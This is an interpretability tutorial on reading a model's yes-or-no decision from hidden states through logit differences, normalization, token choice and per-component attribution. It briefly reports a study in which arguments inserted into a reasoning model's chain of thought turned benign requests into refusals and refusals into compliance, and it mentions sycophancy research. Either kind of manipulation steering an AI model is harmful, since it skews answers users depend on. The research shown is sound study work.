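# Linear readout of binary decisions from neural network hidden states, and when linear approximations hold

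## How a hidden state becomes a yes-or-no decision

A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each possible answer, and the highest score determines its output. When only two answers matter, such as "yes" and "no", the choice depends on the sign of the difference between their scores. In most modern networks each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal vector, so the difference is a weighted sum too. Linear readout means computing that sum, splitting it into parts, looking for early versions of it inside the network, and using slopes to predict what would flip its sign. At the last step the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but earlier in the network the same tools give approximations that range from good to quite bad.

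### From text to the last hidden state

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *Week 1*, a set of Northeastern University course notes on interpretability, presents this process as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell holds a hidden state, the vector at that layer and token position. Information moves up each column from layer to layer, and sideways through attention, which copies information between token positions. The model uses the last hidden state in the final column to predict the next token. After "Miles Davis plays the", for instance, it predicts "trumpet".

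A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, whereas many older designs replaced that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, it has 896. The addition is linear, but the computation inside each layer is not, because attention uses exponentials to compute its weights and the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear activation function.

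After the last layer the model rescales the final state (the final normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding. Out comes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. An image classifier does much the same with one logit per class. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

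Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) concludes from this that logits have no absolute scale. A logit of 12 for "yes" can be interpreted only relative to the logit for "no".

### The logit difference

Let h be the last hidden state after normalization. The final layer has a weight vector for each answer, w_yes and w_no, and sometimes a constant for each, b_yes and b_no (many language models leave the constants out). The two logits are

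z_yes = w_yes·h + b_yes
z_no = w_no·h + b_no

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the logit difference:

m = (w_yes − w_no)·h + (b_yes − b_no)

The model scores "yes" higher than "no" when m is positive, and lower when m is negative. The vector w_yes − w_no is the readout direction, r. Only the part of h along r affects the choice between the two answers.

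The probability of "yes" among the two answers follows in one line. Restrict the softmax to the two logits, then divide top and bottom by exp(z_yes):

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function σ(m), an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at m = 0, about 0.88 at m = 2 and about 0.12 at m = −2. The rest of the vocabulary doesn't affect this value, because both answers have the same denominator in the full softmax and it cancels in their ratio. This means m is also the difference between their log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for analysing models through logit differences. The two-way probability doesn't show how likely the model is to give either answer at all. If a model assigns 0.3% to "yes", 0.1% to "no" and the rest to other words, the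 two-way probability of "yes" is still 0.75.

Working systems use this formula. Qwen3-VL-Reranker is a vision-language model that scores how well an image or page matches a search query. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) describes the score in the model's released code as σ((w_yes − w_no)·h). The report on an earlier text-only relative, *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), prints a version with P(yes) and P(no) in the exponents. If those were probabilities, every score would fall between 0.27 and 0.73, but replacing them with logits or log probabilities gives the sigmoid again. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the same method with different labels, applying the softmax to only the logits of the tokens "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe.

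The sign of m determines the answer to a single prompt, but comparing the size of m across prompts is less reliable. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, a general model not trained for ranking, up to 16 candidates per search and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each. Ranking by the probability of "yes" put a correct candidate first 69.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the retrieval system that supplied the candidates. Asking one question about all the candidates together reached 76.8%. They hypothesize that nothing puts the scores from separate prompts on a shared scale.

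### A flat boundary, and the distance to it

The decision boundary is the set of states h where m = r·h + b = 0, with b = b_yes − b_no. This equation describes a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 896, which is a flat surface with 895 dimensions. The readout direction r is perpendicular to the boundary because r·h has the same value at every boundary point, so the dot product of r with the difference between any two of those points is zero.

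The distance from h to the boundary follows from asking how fast m can fall. Suppose m is positive. A step of length t straight against r lowers m by t‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, and a step of the same length in any other direction lowers it by less. The shortest route to m = 0 therefore has length

distance = |m| / ‖r‖

Margin is easy to confuse with distance to the boundary. Multiplying all the final layer's weights and constants by ten makes every margin ten times larger and moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1, but leaves the boundary and all distances to it unchanged.

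A two-dimensional case, without normalization or constants, shows all the pieces. Let h = (2, 1), w_yes = (1, 0.5) and w_no = (0.2, 0.9). The logits are 2.5 for "yes" and 1.3 for "no". The readout direction is (0.8, −0.4), and

m = 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2

The probability of "yes" is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. The readout direction has length √0.8, about 0.894, so the distance to the boundary is 1.2 / 0.894, about 1.34. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, 1.6), where both logits equal 1.6. Moving h to (3, 3) instead is a longer step, about 2.24, but it runs parallel to the boundary, so both logits rise by 2 and their difference stays at 1.2.

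Some models apply a nonlinear function to the logits after the last matrix. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes a cap that replaces each final logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 40 and 20 become roughly 26.1 and 17.5, so a difference of 20 shrinks to 8.6. The cap never reverses the order of two logits, so the decision boundary is the same hyperplane, and only the margins and probabilities change.

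The decision boundary is flat in the space of the last hidden layer. In the space of an earlier layer, or of the input pixels, the same boundary is generally curved because the layers in between are nonlinear.

### Slopes as predictions

At layers before the last, the main tool is the gradient, which generalizes the slope of a curve. For example, the function f(x) = x² equals 9 at x = 3 and has a slope of 6 there, so a small step s should change it by about 6s. For s = 0.1 this predicts 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For s = 1 it predicts 15, and the true value is 16. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the slope as constant even though it changes along the way. A function of many numbers has one slope for each of them, and the gradient is the list of those slopes. The predicted change is the dot product of the gradient with the step. If the output is a vector, stacking the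 gradients of its entries gives a matrix called the Jacobian. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) approximates the change in a language model's output probabilities as the Jacobian times a small change in the hidden state.

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the last hidden state is r at every point, so the first-order prediction is exact for a step of any length. For the probability, the first-order prediction is only approximate. In the example above, the slope of the sigmoid at m = 1.2 is about 0.178, so the first-order estimate is that moving to the boundary lowers the probability from 0.77 to 0.56, when it actually falls to 0.5. Errors like this come from the sigmoid alone, which is a good reason to measure changes in logits.

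### Three meanings of "linear"

The claim that a network's decision is linear can mean three things. The first is that the last step, from final hidden state to logit difference, is linear, which is nearly true by construction. The second is that a linear formula can recover some piece of information from an earlier layer. The third is that the part of the network between that earlier layer and the output behaves like a linear function. The second and third have to be tested empirically, and the results vary with the model, the layer and the kind of information.

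A decision can be linear in the last hidden state but not in an earlier layer. Suppose a middle layer of an invented network holds three numbers a, b and c, each either 1 or −1. Later layers multiply a by b, discard c, and put the product into the last hidden state, from which a linear readout computes a logit difference of 2ab. A linear formula at the middle layer can recover a, b or c without error, even though c has no effect on the answer. No linear formula there can recover the answer itself, because the "yes" cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sit at opposite corners of a square in the plane of a and b, the "no" cases sit at the other two, and no straight line separates the pairs. First-order prediction can also fail badly. At a = b = 1, the logit difference is 2 and its slope in each of a and b is 2. If both flip to −1, the first-order prediction is −6, but the true value is still 2.

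The first claim needs only small corrections in real models. These models normalize the last layer's output before computing the logits, dividing the state by a measure of its size, and Gemma 2 also caps the logits. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and took gradients at the last layer's output, before normalization. With two fixed answers and no cap, the gradients for different inputs point in almost exactly the same direction. Their lengths can differ because normalization scales each state differently.

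According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the best-known theorems on linear structure in language models apply only to the last layer, because they define the model as a softmax over products of the last hidden state and the unembedding vectors. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

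Evidence for the second claim comes mostly from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states. A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the labels. Lee and colleagues recount work on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, in which probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Other information seems to have no single direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

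Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the hidden state is a sum of one fixed vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's value. They are linearly accessible if each feature's value can be recovered by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a probe vector for that feature. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, because a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a hidden state with on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions, whereas linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

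A successful probe also does not show that later layers use the information it finds, as the number c illustrates. Ferrando and colleagues treat probe accuracy as evidence of correlation only. Neuroscience has the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a study in which experimenters could decode the category of a viewed object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers usually change it inside the network and see whether the output changes with it.

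The third claim is the strongest, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lee and colleagues review experiments that fitted one linear map per relation, from a middle-layer state for a subject to the final state for the related object. The maps worked well for country and capital but not for company and chief executive, although the model had learned both kinds of fact. Later work found that linear maps tend to succeed for pairs that often appear together in the training text, but this is only a correlation so far and may have other causes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested the Jacobian of single transformer layers and found errors of around 5% for small perturbations. A decision usually passes through dozens of layers, and a useful intervention is often not small, so the single-layer figure cannot replace a measurement across all of those layers.

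## Writing down the decision: answer tokens, position and final normalization

The formula m = r·h + b applies to one pair of tokens at one position in the text, and h is the state after normalization. A behaviour such as agreeing or refusing does not specify which tokens or position to use, so researchers have to choose them, and their choice can change the result by more than the effect they want to measure.

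### Choosing the answer tokens

A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, has four for "yes" (lower case or capitalized, each with or without a leading space) and four for "no". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows how the choice of tokens affects scores on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. One readout compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, but the model never wrote either token across 9,000 questions. It always wrote the capitalized forms with the space, because of how its tokenizer treats a word that follows the label opening the model's turn. On the hardest questions, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.761 with the unused pair and 0.822 with all eight tokens, although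 its answers were the same.

The unused pair did carry some information. Its logit difference was positive on all 3,893 questions that the model answered with "Yes", but also on 924 of the 1,644 "No" answers in the hardest set, much like a working readout with a misplaced threshold. Copying token numbers to a model with another vocabulary is worse. The eight-token comparison scored an F1 of zero on two such models, while looking up the tokens in each model's own tokenizer gave between 0.80 and 0.92 on all five models in the study. Jayakumar and Thilak also surveyed six papers that report improvements on the hardest questions. None states its readout, and five report gains smaller than the 6.1-point difference that the choice of tokens can make. Those gains may still be real, since a paper that used the same readout throughout would have made a fair comparison.

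With several tokens per answer, there are two common ways to combine them. One sums their probabilities. Let Y be the set of "yes" tokens and N the set of "no" tokens. The softmax denominator cancels as before, and the difference in log probability is

m = log Σ_{i in Y} exp(z_i) − log Σ_{j in N} exp(z_j)

Each term is a log-sum-exp, a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the biggest logit in its set and exceeds it by at most log n, where n is the number of tokens in the set. This m is no longer linear in h. Its gradient is

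Σ_{i in Y} a_i w_i − Σ_{j in N} b_j w_j

where a_i is token i's share of the probability in Y, and b_j is token j's share in N. The readout direction has become a difference of weighted averages, and it rotates as the shares change. If one token holds nearly all the probability in each set, the shares barely move and the single-pair formula is a good approximation.

The other way compares the largest logit in Y with the largest in N. This matches greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. Jayakumar and Thilak prove that the comparison gives the same answer as the first output token whenever that token is in Y or N, apart from some exact ties. Ties happen because 16-bit arithmetic rounds the logits coarsely. In one run, the two maxima were equal on 8 of 3,000 questions. The boundary under this rule consists of flat pieces, one for each pair of leading tokens,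 one from Y and one from N.

Greedy decoding and the summed readout can disagree. Suppose the "yes" tokens have logits 2.0 and 1.9, and the "no" tokens have 2.3 and −5. Greedy decoding outputs "no", but the summed readout is +0.34, which favors "yes". With four tokens per answer, a disagreement requires the two largest logits to be within log 4 (about 1.39) of each other. On the hardest image questions, the average gap was below this limit, at 0.70 for false "yes" answers and 0.96 for false "no" answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) had the same problem with lettered options. Its first readout summed two forms of each letter and missed answers that begin with a bracket, as in "(B)". Adding the bracketed tokens was not enough, because the letter with the largest total was not always the letter of the most probable token.

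Summing the probabilities within each set is better for questions about sampled text, where any form of "yes" counts. Averaging the logits within each set would keep the readout linear, but it amounts to comparing geometric means of probabilities, so a form the model never uses can greatly lower the score for its answer.

### Token sets for refusal

Refusal has no natural pair of answer tokens, so Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used the log-sum-exp difference between a set of refusal tokens and a set of compliance tokens. To test how much their results depended on these sets, they compared their hand-picked list on three models with a list based on typical refusal openings (which for these models reduces to the token "I") and with two lists built from data. For the data-built lists, they collected replies to separate prompts, sorted them into refusals and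 compliant answers, and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared in the first eight tokens of replies in one group than in the other. They kept the top three tokens on each side for one list and the top eight for the other.

The resulting lists are a little odd. For Qwen3-14B, the top three refusal tokens are "I", " or" and "'m", and the compliance tokens include " of" and "Here". The method selects tokens from anywhere in the first eight positions, but the readout scores them all as candidates for the first. In Qwen3-8B, the total that the feed-forward blocks added to the refusal score just before the visible answer (for harmful prompts relative to harmless ones) ranged from 12.3 to 21.9, depending on the list. Feed-forward blocks still contributed more than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list, and in the exception they contributed 7.16 against attention's 7.73.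 The results therefore support this ordering much more strongly than any particular number of logits.

Weng and colleagues also scored 16 control vocabularies to check that the feed-forward blocks were not just contributing more to all words. After post-training, the blocks' positive contribution to refusal words was 4.2 times the typical contribution to control words, up from 1.1 times in the base models. Similar controls would be useful for any behaviour without an obvious pair of answers.

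### A positive difference does not make "yes" the top token

"Yes" and "no" can both rank far below another token. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten language models and found that they fall roughly in proportion to the logarithm of rank, with a slope of about 1.4 to 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the first and second tokens are about one logit apart. The 100th and 200th tokens are also about one logit apart, though the model would hardly ever write either.

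A fairly large share of the probability doesn't ensure that the top token is correct either. On questions where the tokens that could begin the correct answer held at least 20% of the probability in total, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found 128 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B in which the top token was not one of them. This can happen when probability is spread over several correct forms and one wrong form holds more than any of them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) computes margins among content words only, and evaluates free generation separately because a model may begin with another kind of token.

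Reporting the total probability of both answers alongside m remedies this problem. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of all valid answers among the five most likely tokens. It flags a condition as only partially observed if the total is below 0.90, though the exact threshold is a matter of judgement.

### Choosing the position

For a direct question, the usual position to read is the last token of the prompt, because its hidden state predicts the first token of the reply. This works if the prompt gets the model to answer immediately. A refusal, however, may not be identifiable from its first token. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". The first token is "I", which also opens "I can help you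 with". The word "sorry" is the third token, and the refusal is settled at the seventh, which is "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't".

A few refusals come later still. Among 8,512 refusals that seven models generated with greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues identified 31 that open as if complying and then decline, a median of 22 tokens into the reply. Even so, a linear classifier trained on the state at the last prompt token gave a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal at least 99.2% of the time in each model. The outcome can therefore usually be predicted before the reply begins, and a readout that uses "I" or "Here" at that position measures a proxy for the decision.

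Moving the readout to the seventh token has its own drawback. It requires feeding the model the words "I'm sorry, but I", and after those words the reply is nearly always a refusal. Another option is to score each complete answer by adding the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + …

Scoring the whole answer includes the word that matters, and it is necessary for numbers with several digits. Work on numerical answers has to distinguish "2" from "23", so *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* scores "23" by multiplying the probability of "2" by that of "3" after "2", and counts a lone "2" only if the text then ends. But each token's probability comes from a different hidden state, so no single readout direction gives the total score. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since every extra token multiplies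 the probability by a number below one.

Chat templates also make it easy to choose the wrong position, because the model's turn may open before the position that predicts its first visible word. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3's template still inserts an empty reasoning block between the two. Weng and colleagues therefore measure at the position immediately before the first visible answer token. Between the opening of the turn and that position, the feed-forward total for refusal rose by 2.6 to 20.0, depending on the model and the token list. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead reads the token before the header of the model's turn for three ordinary chat models, and the token that ends the prompt for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Both conventions are defensible, but they use different hidden states.

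In a reasoning model, a reading at the end of the prompt can come before the decision is final. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments for or against refusing into GPT-OSS's reasoning. Arguments that a request was harmful turned all seven benign requests tested into refusals, and arguments that it was acceptable turned six of ten refusals into compliance. The samples are small, but they show that the decision can still change after the prompt ends. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) measures the decision twice, once directly after the question and once after the model has written two to four sentences of reasoning. The final cue and the YES/NO scoring are identical both times, so the written reasoning is the only intended difference.

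### How often the readout matches the written answer

The first-token readout and the written answer agree almost perfectly in some settings and less than half the time in others. Agreement is highest when the prompt tightly constrains how the model can answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model checkpoints multiple-choice questions that ended in "Answer:", read the logits of the option letters, and let each model continue writing. The written letter matched the readout at least 98.5% of the time for all but two checkpoints, both base models that sometimes wrote no letter, in the worst case on about a tenth of the questions. In single-turn prompts, models wrote a letter and then argued against it at most 0.2% of the time.

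Fine-tuning can spoil a readout that worked on the original model, so checking only that model is not enough for a comparison across training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* requires at least 97% agreement from each checkpoint. With the summed readout, 8 of its 33 Gemma checkpoints fell short, although none had agreement below 95.6%. The first-token readout also failed after some further, harmless fine-tuning, and the study switched to written answers.

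A model's written answer is less likely to match its most probable answer when the question asks for a rating or an opinion. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models to rate general statements and compared each written rating with the most probable one. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95–99% of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58% on one question. Both models put nearly all the probability on valid answers, so stray tokens did not cause the mismatch. The study points to technical reasons for some of the gap, such as numbers that the model writes one token at a time and small differences in how the two runs split the prompt into tokens. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the written and most probable answers disagreed more than 60% of the time on a dataset of subjective questions, and the written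 answer was more stable when the prompt changed.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a different fault, found by asking about both a statement and its negation. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout gave "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. When the model stated its probabilities in words instead, it gave "no" to both in 10 pairs and "yes" to both in 47. A general preference for the token "no" would produce the first-token result by lowering m on both questions. Whatever the cause, m = 0 cannot be assumed to be a neutral threshold.

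Some disagreement comes from sampling alone. If a model samples in proportion to its probabilities and writes one of the two answers, it writes the less likely one with probability 1 − σ(|m|), or 23% at a margin of 1.2. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) derives a similar result for choices between pronouns, where disagreement under sampling is least likely when the favoured pronoun has the highest possible probability. Greedy decoding removes this source of disagreement.

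The written answer can also be an unreliable reference. Jayakumar and Thilak found that searching InstructBLIP's replies for "yes" or "no" gave an F1 of 0.667, the same as answering "yes" to everything, while the logit readout gave at least 0.82. The search picked up the wrong word because the decoded text did not begin with the answer. In long replies, the first token may hardly matter. On a set of school mathematics problems, an instruction-tuned Gemma model put nearly all its probability on a single opening token, but *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that forcing any of the 20 most likely openings led to a correct solution about equally often. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and set phrases until it reaches the first token with content, which requires generating the reply before choosing the position.

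### What RMSNorm does to the decision

Once the tokens and position are fixed, the remaining step is final normalization. Let x be the state before normalization, with d entries. RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square,

s(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Write r′ for the readout direction with each entry multiplied by its gain. For one pair of tokens and no output constants, the logit difference is

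m = r′·x / s(x)

The denominator is always positive, so m has the same sign as r′·x. The decision is exactly linear in x, and its boundary is a flat hyperplane through the origin. The size of m is not linear, because s(x) changes with x. (Real implementations add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the sign alone.)

Take the earlier vector (2, 1) as the state before normalization, with both gains equal to 1. Its root mean square is √2.5, about 1.58, so the normalized state is about (1.26, 0.63). The readout direction is still (0.8, −0.4), and

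m = 1.2 / 1.58 = 0.76

Doubling the state to (4, 2) doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so m stays at 0.76, but the state's distance from the boundary doubles from 1.34 to 2.68. The step to (3, 3) left m at 1.2 without normalization. With normalization, it lowers m to 0.4, because the state gets longer while r′·x stays the same.

A change of notation makes the reason clearer. The length of x is √d times s(x), so if θ is the angle between x and r′,

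m = √d ‖r′‖ cos θ

Only the direction of x matters. In the example √d ‖r′‖ is 1.265 and cos θ is 0.6, and no state of any length can have a margin above 1.265. The gradient of m with respect to x is

(r′ − (r′·x / ‖x‖²) x) / s(x)

The gradient of m is r′ without its component along x, divided by s(x). On the boundary, r′·x is zero, so the gradient points exactly along r′. Elsewhere its direction differs from that of r′, but only slightly if x and r′ are nearly perpendicular. This is consistent with the nearly parallel gradients that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. Holding s(x) constant would make m linear again, and methods for dividing m among a network's parts often use this approximation.

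### Biases bend the boundary

LayerNorm first subtracts the average of x from every entry, then divides by the standard deviation and applies the gains. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so on its own it leaves the boundary flat. But LayerNorm usually also adds a learned bias vector β after the gains. The final layer may have its own constants too: Narashiman and colleagues include such an output bias in their general formula for the logits. Both kinds end up in one number,

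c = r·β + b_yes − b_no

and the logit difference becomes

m = u·x / s(x) + c

where u is r′ with its average subtracted from each entry, and s(x) is now the standard deviation. The boundary is the set of states where u·x = −c·s(x). If c is zero, this is a hyperplane again. If not, the boundary is generally a cone: doubling x doubles both sides of the equation, so whenever a state is on the boundary, the whole ray from the origin through it is too.

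RMSNorm with an output constant behaves the same way, as the two-dimensional example shows. Without a constant, the answer is "yes" if x is within 90 degrees of r′. With c = −0.5, the margin at (2, 1) falls to 0.26, and only states within about 67 degrees of r′ give "yes". With c = −1, the limit is about 38 degrees, so the answer at (2, 1), which is 53 degrees from r′, changes to "no". The boundary is a pair of rays in two dimensions and an ordinary cone around r′ in three. If |c| exceeds 1.265, no boundary exists, because the state's contribution to the margin is never larger than 1.265 in size.

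A few lines of code can check whether this matters in a real model by computing c from the weights and comparing it with √d ‖u‖, or with √d ‖r′‖ for RMSNorm. If c is a tiny fraction of that number, the cone is nearly flat.

### Capping the logits

A cap such as Gemma 2's preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the result of comparing two tokens or two maxima. How much it shrinks the difference depends on the original logits. A gap of 20 shrinks to 8.6 between logits of 40 and 20, but only to 17.5 between logits of 20 and 0. The cap also multiplies each answer's weight vector in the gradient by its own slope factor, so the gradient no longer points along r, even in the space after normalization.

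Capping the logits is not guaranteed to preserve the sign of the decision when each answer is summed over a set of tokens. Suppose "yes" has one token with a logit of 40 and "no" has two tokens at 39 each. Before the cap, the log-sum-exp difference is 40 − (39 + log 2), or about +0.31. After the cap, the three logits are about 26.10, 25.85 and 25.85, and the difference is about −0.44. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" because the cap reduces the lead of the "yes" token from 1 to about 0.25, while the second "no" token still adds log 2, or about 0.69.

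### A checklist for reporting a readout

- Name the model checkpoint and numerical precision, and give the full prompt, including the chat template and any words placed at the start of the reply.
- List every answer token by number and by text, showing leading spaces, and take the numbers from that model's own tokenizer.
- State the rule for combining tokens (one pair, largest logit or summed probability) and what happens in a tie.
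- Identify the hidden state by the token it predicts, and say whether any reasoning comes before it.
- Give the total probability of the two answers, and how often the most probable token belongs to neither.
- Say whether the state comes from before or after final normalization, which biases the formula includes, and whether the logits are capped.
- Compare the readout with written answers for every checkpoint, and give the decoding settings and the rule for extracting the answer.
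- If the behaviour has no obvious pair of words, repeat the main result with a second token set.

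## Dividing the logit difference among the network's components

Once the tokens, position and normalization are fixed, the logit difference m is a single number for the whole network, and direct logit attribution divides it among the network's parts. A transformer's last hidden state is the sum of everything its layers added, so a linear readout of that state is also a sum, with one term per part.

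### The calculation

Let x be the residual stream at the readout position, after the last layer and before final normalization. It equals

x = e + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L

where e is the vector the token started with, a_l is the attention output of layer l, and f_l is the output of its feed-forward block. These terms divide further. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work independently, and its output is the sum of theirs. A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Both kinds of layer may also add a constant.

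Final normalization divides x by its scale s(x). To get terms that add up, compute s(x) once from the complete state and divide every part by that same number. A component that wrote the vector p then contributes

r′·p / s(x)

where r′ is the readout direction with the normalization gains included. Adding this up over all the components gives r′·x / s(x), which is m. If the model has output constants, they get an entry of their own. For LayerNorm, the direction u, with its average subtracted, replaces r′.

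A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different token positions, so its contribution can be split by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these contributions over two spans of the prompt to compare how much each span adds to the next token's logit. Its formula ignores normalization. Leaving out s(x) doesn't change the relative contributions within one prompt, because s(x) scales them all equally, but leaving out the gains changes the readout direction.

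*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also splits the readout direction, writing it as a weighted sum of learned feature directions plus a remainder. In one example, Qwen3.5-2B is given a prompt that describes a source that has not been checked yet and ends with "The appropriate next action is to". A table divides the margin of "verify" over "assume", with a row for each layer's update, a column for each feature, and a column for the remainder, so that the entries add up to the full margin.

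### Which heads choose the name

The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

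The TransformerLens library's tutorial, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, works through the attribution on eight similar prompts, paired so that the two names swap roles. Averaging over each pair cancels the model's output constants, which otherwise raise the logit for "John" by about one relative to "Mary". The average logit difference is 3.552, and projecting the scaled final state on the readout direction gives the same value.

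Almost all of this total comes from attention layer 9 (counting from zero, so layer 11 is the last). Attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it, and the feed-forward blocks contribute little. Only a few of the 144 attention heads have a large effect. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9) add a lot to the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 subtract a lot. Head 10.7 contributes roughly −1.9 logits, which makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one.

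Wang and colleagues had found the same heads by intervening on the model. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with what it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only by paths that avoid all other heads. The margin dropped sharply when they replaced the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose sharply for 10.7 and 11.10. They called the first three name movers, because these heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower those names' logits.

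A head can lower the correct answer's logit on one task because it makes a correction that is useful in general. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. In the indirect-object task, the repeated word is the correct answer, so the head's contribution is negative.

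### The error from fixing the scale

Removing a component would change s(x), and the attribution ignores this. The two-dimensional example shows how much it can matter. The state is (2, 1), the readout direction is (0.8, −0.4), and m is 0.76 with RMSNorm. Suppose one component wrote p = (1.5, 0) and another wrote q = (0.5, 1). At the fixed scale of 1.58, their contributions are

p: (0.8 × 1.5) / 1.58 = 0.76
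q: (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1) / 1.58 = 0

The contributions add up to the logit difference, m = 0.76, and q contributes 0 because it is perpendicular to the readout direction. However, q still lowers the logit difference by making the state longer. Without q, the state is (1.5, 0), its root mean square falls to 1.06, and the logit difference rises to 1.2 / 1.06 = 1.13. Removing p instead reduces the logit difference to 0, a loss of 0.76, which matches p's contribution. The losses from removing p and q separately are 0.76 and −0.37, so they don't add up to m.

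The size of the error follows from the same arithmetic. Let k be a component's contribution, S the original scale and S′ the scale after removal. Without output constants, the new margin is (S/S′)(m − k), so the contribution exceeds the actual loss by

(S/S′ − 1)(m − k)

The error is the relative change in scale multiplied by the sum of the other components' contributions. For p, that sum is zero, so there is no error. For q, the sum is 0.76 and the scale ratio is 1.49, so the error is 0.49 × 0.76 ≈ 0.37.

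The formula also gives a reason to use logit differences rather than single logits. In one of TransformerLens's prompts, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has 15.35. Ignoring constants, a scale ratio of 1.02 raises the logit of "Mary" by about 0.36, but raises the difference between the two logits by only about 0.05.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small and compared the model with a version that has no such error. They made that version by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between, because changing them all at once ruined the model. A control model received the same number of fine-tuning steps but kept its LayerNorms.

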